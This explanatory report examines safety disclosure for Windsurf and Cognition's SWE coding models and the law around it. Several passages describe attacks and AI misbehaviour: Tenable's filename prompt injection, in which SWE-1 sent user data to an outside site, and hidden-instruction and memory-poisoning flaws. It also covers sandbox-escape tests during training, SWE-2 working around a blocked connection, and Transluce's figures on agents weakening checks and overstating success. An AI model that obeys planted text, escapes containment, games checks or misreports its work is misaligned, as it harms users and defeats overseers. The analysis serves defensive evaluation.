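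Cognition described the evaluation's three parts in a later post announcing that it was joining an industry group on open-model security. The evaluation tests whether a model repeats propaganda, complies with problematic requests, or writes less secure code depending on whom it is working for. An ordinary coding benchmark would not detect the third problem, but a tester could check for it by giving a model the same programming job many times, changing only the client's name, and comparing the number of security holes.

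Cognition (2026) also argued that testers should examine a coding agent in the harness where it writes code, since a model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out as a programming task. It gave one example, a surveillance scenario that it ran eight times on each model. Kimi K2.7 did the work every time, while SWE-1.7 always refused, citing civil-rights and privacy problems.

A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the extra training almost certainly changed how the model responds to that scenario. Eight runs are weaker evidence of how reliably the model refuses, because one that refused only 70% of the time would still refuse all eight times in about 6% of such tests. The 87% applies to tasks chosen because other models refuse them, not to requests in general. Cognition's posts on X don't give the number of tasks, the models it compared or SWE-1.7's own percentage.

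Even so, the result is a practical reason to want to know which base model SWE-1 was built on. Further training can remove much of a base model's willingness to do harmful work, but only if the developer checks for it.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) includes a section on the model's behaviour, based on internal use. It praises SWE-2 for being resourceful "within the user's boundaries". In one case, when a connection it needed was unavailable, SWE-2 pieced the data together from the history of a Slack channel it could already read. That workaround was harmless, but a habit of looking for another way in when the obvious one is blocked could do harm in a different setting. The section has no measurements of how far SWE-2 will go to get around a block.

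By November Cognition was deliberately training for cybersecurity work, and it began to restrict access as a result. SWE-2 Flash scored 34.8% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, up from 11.3% for its base model. Cognition explained in *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) that attackers could use the same skills, so it would not release the weights publicly for now. It was building a programme to share them securely with trusted companies and research labs.

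Withholding the weights stops people from retraining the model to remove its restraint or running it where nobody can monitor it, but they can still misuse it through the product. SWE-2 Flash was free to use in Cognition's editor until the end of November. Cognition reported no tests of how the model responds to an attacker's requests.

SWE-2.1 is much better at hacking than SWE-2. Cognition reported that it scored 80.0% on ExploitBench, up from 36.1% for SWE-2 but behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 91% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 100%. In ExploitGym, where a model proves that it has broken in by retrieving hidden text called a flag, SWE-2.1 captured 44.8% of the flags, compared with 18.1% for SWE-2.

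These scores also limit what anyone can infer from tests of a base model. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published a preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 both start from Kimi K3, yet one scores more than twice as high as the other on ExploitBench. Outside tests of the base model are a useful starting point, but Cognition's own training made too much difference for them to replace tests of the finished model.

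The most specific safety information in the SWE family concerns SWE-2.1's training. Cognition had staff attack the training set-up, especially the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which the model practises. It also added a standing test that asks the model to escape from its sandbox and alerts researchers if it succeeds. The model found new holes four times during training, after staff had searched extensively, and Cognition wrote that researchers responded immediately each time. Because the model was supposed to try to escape, the four cases are evidence of its skill and of weak spots in the sandbox, but not that it tries to escape unprompted.

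For users, Cognition added safeguards that detect and block what it calls "a narrow set of high-harm activities". SWE-2.1 Cyber, a separate edition for the company's security product, has looser safeguards to allow defensive work. In describing the safeguards, Cognition does not say how often they stop harmful requests or interfere with legitimate ones, and does not refer readers to a system card.

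## What outsiders said about coding agents without safety documents

Nobody seems to have publicly criticised SWE-1 for its missing system card. VentureBeat, InfoQ and McKay wrote about the models' performance, cost and integration with the editor. Commenters in *Windsurf SWE-1* discussed the value of the company's data, the cost of Claude models, and why Windsurf would train its own models if OpenAI was about to buy it.

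One commenter speculated that OpenAI was letting Windsurf keep its own brand so that Windsurf would take the backlash for technical faults. The commenter thought this was smart, but Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through two months later. The closest thing to a request for documentation came from the Product Hunt user who asked whether customers' code was used for training.

This silence doesn't show that people thought a card was unnecessary. Reporters covering a launch rely mostly on what the company tells them, and a coding agent without a card was not unusual in May 2025. The criticism below is about other products or the industry as a whole.

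### Complaints about undisclosed base models

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, linked to Cognition's announcement of SWE-1.5 on 29 October 2025. Cursor had released its Composer-1 model the same day. Willison wrote that neither company appeared willing to share details of the open model it had started from. He later added that he thought SWE-1.5 was built on GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. If he was right, SWE-1.6 was also built on GLM, because it started from the same pre-trained model. Willison was otherwise positive about SWE-1.5. He found it very fast and saw much merit in training a model on a company's own tools.

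Cursor faced a sharper dispute in March 2026, when it announced Composer 2 without naming the base model. It then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi and added its own training. Cursor wrote that leaving this out of its blog post "was a miss" and promised to name the base model in future posts. Some developers complained that a later post still didn't mention Kimi. Cursor did name it in the technical report on Composer 2.

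Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described the criticism as being about Cursor's use of a Chinese model. Cursor conceded only that it had failed to disclose that use, which is a different complaint. Willison and Cursor's critics were mainly asking where the models came from and who deserved credit for them, not for safety tests.

### How many developers publish safety evaluations

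Three surveys show how common SWE-1's lack of safety documents was, though none of them scored Windsurf's models.

In *The AI Agent Index* (2025), Casper, Bailey and colleagues recorded what was publicly known about 67 agents at the end of 2024, less than five months before SWE-1. They searched public sources and asked each developer for corrections, and 36% replied. Developers had released documentation for 47 of the agents, but results of their own safety evaluations for only five. Six agents had public reports of outside safety testing. Three-quarters of the agents specialised in software engineering or operating a computer, so the sample is close to Windsurf's field.

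The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, responded to these figures in February 2025 in *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight*. It called the rapid growth of agents a dangerous trend, given how little anyone knew about preventing harmful behaviour. It was writing about agents in general, three months before SWE-1 came out.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all the agents. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

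Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even this count depends on what qualifies as an agent's own card. The sample entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, and elsewhere in the same paper Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated cards. The two editions also used different selection rules, so the change from five of 67 to five of 30 doesn't show that disclosure improved.

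Windsurf, Cursor and Devin were among the 95 candidates for the 2025 AI Agent Index, but none appears in the final list on its website. This is probably because the selection rules excluded tools that only write code, although the paper doesn't give a reason for each product. Claude Code qualified because it can do general tasks by writing and running code. Windsurf's Cascade also has terminal access, so the two products differ little in this respect. As a result, the most detailed survey of agent safety documents leaves out much of the market that SWE-1 belonged to.

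Leon Staufer, who led the study, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers document the underlying language model but publish little about the agent built on it. An agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect its behaviour. Windsurf's launch post for SWE-1 included no safety tests of the model or the agent.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies, rather than individual agents, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These included whether a developer names the models its own model derives from, tells users that it trains on their data, and publishes risk evaluations at release. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40, partly because the index had changed its indicators and added companies.

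They found that these 13 large model developers tend to publish some risk evaluations, but usually without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Windsurf, Cognition and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, were not among the 13.

### Security findings on the Windsurf editor

Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a prompt-injection flaw in version 1.10.7 of the Windsurf editor. Text in a file's name could reach the model along with the user's request. In a test with SWE-1, the agent followed instructions in a filename and sent information about the user's machine and project to an outside website without asking for approval.

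The security company Tenable reported the flaw on 15 July 2025, the day after Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf, which may help explain the slow response. In September Windsurf replied that it was still considering a solution and believed that existing protections helped. The main one was a prompt that asks users whether they trust whoever created a folder. Tenable objected that answering no turns off the AI features altogether. It published the flaw on 14 October with no fix available. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 4.6 out of 10 under the newest scoring system.

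The attack worked only because the model obeyed text that the user had not written and the editor let it use a tool to open a web address without approval. Tenable suggested requiring approval for that tool, a fix that would work whichever model was running. The advisory shows that SWE-1 could be fooled this way, but it doesn't compare SWE-1 with other models, so it doesn't show that SWE-1 was easier to fool than Claude or GPT.

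Other researchers found faults that belong more clearly to the editor. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* collects several of them:

- **Hidden instructions:** Cascade could follow instructions in project files written in characters that a person can't see.
- **Persistent memory:** Cascade can save notes for later sessions without asking. A planted instruction could get into those notes and keep working after the user had closed the original project.
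- **File access (CVE-2025-62353):** The agent could read and change files outside the project folder, even where the user had put restrictions in place. The flaw affected versions up to 1.12.12 and has a severity of 9.8 out of 10.
- **Settings (CVE-2026-30615):** Hostile web content could change the editor's configuration and run code without any action by the user. Researchers disclosed this flaw in 2026, long after SWE-1's release.

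Adversa AI's overall ratings of the editor, which include several marks of "5 / 4", are less useful than the severity scores for individual flaws. Adversa AI also sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding risk.

A more cautious model might have ignored some of the hidden instructions, but no model could have fixed the file-access flaw, because the restrictions failed in the editor's own code. A system card covering only SWE-1 would not have revealed that flaw, but it could have reported how often the model obeyed planted text, so users would have known how much they were relying on the editor's other protections. Those protections can also depend on the model, because one setting lets it decide which commands are safe to run. Adversa AI calls this "circular trust", since a model that an attacker has already misled then judges its own next command.

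### What laws and voluntary commitments required

No law or commitment required Windsurf to publish a system card in May 2025. The rules that have since come into force would probably not require a company of its size to publish one either.

The main voluntary standard was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, to assess their models before release and to be open about how they did it. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. Windsurf didn't sign, and it said SWE-1 fell short of the absolute frontier. OpenAI's signature might have become relevant if OpenAI had completed its purchase of Windsurf.

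The legal rules depend largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If Windsurf had started from an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, training that base model would have taken about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or certain other media. The hypothetical base model is well above that threshold. But a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.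 A small team doing post-training would be unlikely to reach that. If Windsurf had trained a similar model from scratch, it would probably have counted as the provider.

Even then, the Act would not have required a public safety card. Ordinary providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act requires safety evaluations only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Models already on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Only SWE-1-mini is still in use, and it is the least likely of the three to count as general-purpose because it only predicts the next edit.

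California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is about 26 times the compute of the imaginary base model. Developers of covered models must publish a short report with each new one, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. Cognition put Windsurf's annual recurring revenue at $82 million when it announced the purchase.

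| Rule | Applies from | Main threshold | A company like Windsurf in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024, voluntary | Signature | Did not sign |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | About 10²³ operations, or a third of the base's compute for a company modifying a model | Probably outside if it post-trained an open model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Almost certainly outside |
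| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier models and more than $500 million in revenue | Outside on revenue |

The California law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that deletes a folder or leaks a password falls far below that threshold. A larger company could therefore comply fully and still publish nothing about the ways a coding agent is most likely to harm its users.

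### Should a release like SWE-1 come with a card?

A coding agent's terminal access is the best reason to expect a safety document, because agents sometimes do serious things that nobody asked for. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions, using AI models as judges. In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions unrelated to SWE-1, the judges found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in 1.8%. At those rates, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would meet a severe case of each kind about once a week.

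In Transluce's own sessions, however, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The size of that gap suggests that the rates depend heavily on the users, the tasks and the choice of model, so neither figure can be used for SWE-1. Finding its rate would have required testing SWE-1 in Cascade.

SWE-1's narrow purpose is a good reason for a shorter safety card. A defender of Windsurf could point out that it worked in one editor, for people who could mostly read the code it wrote, and that nobody needed to know how it handled medical questions. The narrow purpose is a weaker reason for having no card, because a model that can run any command can do more than the label "coding" suggests.

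SWE-1 was also weaker than models already on sale. That doesn't reduce the risk of accidents, but it suggests that the added risk from misuse was small, provided that SWE-1 refused harmful requests about as often as, say, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in the same menu. If Claude refused to write a piece of malware and SWE-1 agreed, SWE-1 would have been more useful to an attacker. Windsurf could have compared how often the two models refused by giving both the same few hundred requests.

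Free distribution somewhat strengthens the case for publishing safety documents. Windsurf gave every user unlimited access to SWE-1-lite, including hobbyists with no security team and no way to ask for private test results. The best counterargument is that Cascade required approval before running commands unless the user chose otherwise, which protected free and paying users alike. Tenable's finding weakens that argument, because the tool that opened web pages required no approval.

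Whether Windsurf should have disclosed the base model is harder to judge. A company may have commercial reasons for keeping it secret, and further training can change a model so much that tests of the base no longer apply. Albergotti reports that the AI company CTGT trained a new model on the output of a DeepSeek model. Across 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not take on the original's political censorship. Albergotti concluded that other guardrails might be just as easy to remove. The experiment involved one pair of models and didn't test general safety, so his conclusion is more a reasonable worry than a finding. Still, the experiment suggests that results for the finished model matter more than the name of the base. Windsurf published neither, though it could have released the results without naming the base.

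The "frontier" label is the weakest reason to demand a safety card, because a company could avoid a requirement based on the word alone by choosing another word, without changing the model or its access to the terminal. Windsurf did, however, gain some prestige from a word that other companies had tied to safety promises.

The remaining issue is the cost to a small team. The expensive parts of a large laboratory's card, such as tests of biological weapons knowledge with expert comparisons, were the least necessary for SWE-1. Windsurf had already built a system for running its models through prepared tasks and scoring the results, so adding tasks with planted instructions or risky commands would have cost much less than starting from nothing. Small companies can also be open. AI21 Labs, which is far smaller than Google or Meta, scored 66 in the index by Wan and colleagues, well above both.

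Publishing a poor safety result lets rivals quote it and may encourage attackers. If companies had to publish, they could also produce empty documents. Casper and colleagues decided against scoring developers partly because companies might respond with perfunctory, selective disclosure. A short safety card for a coding agent would be harder to fake if it had to state the number of tests, what counted as a failure, and which of the editor's protections were switched on.
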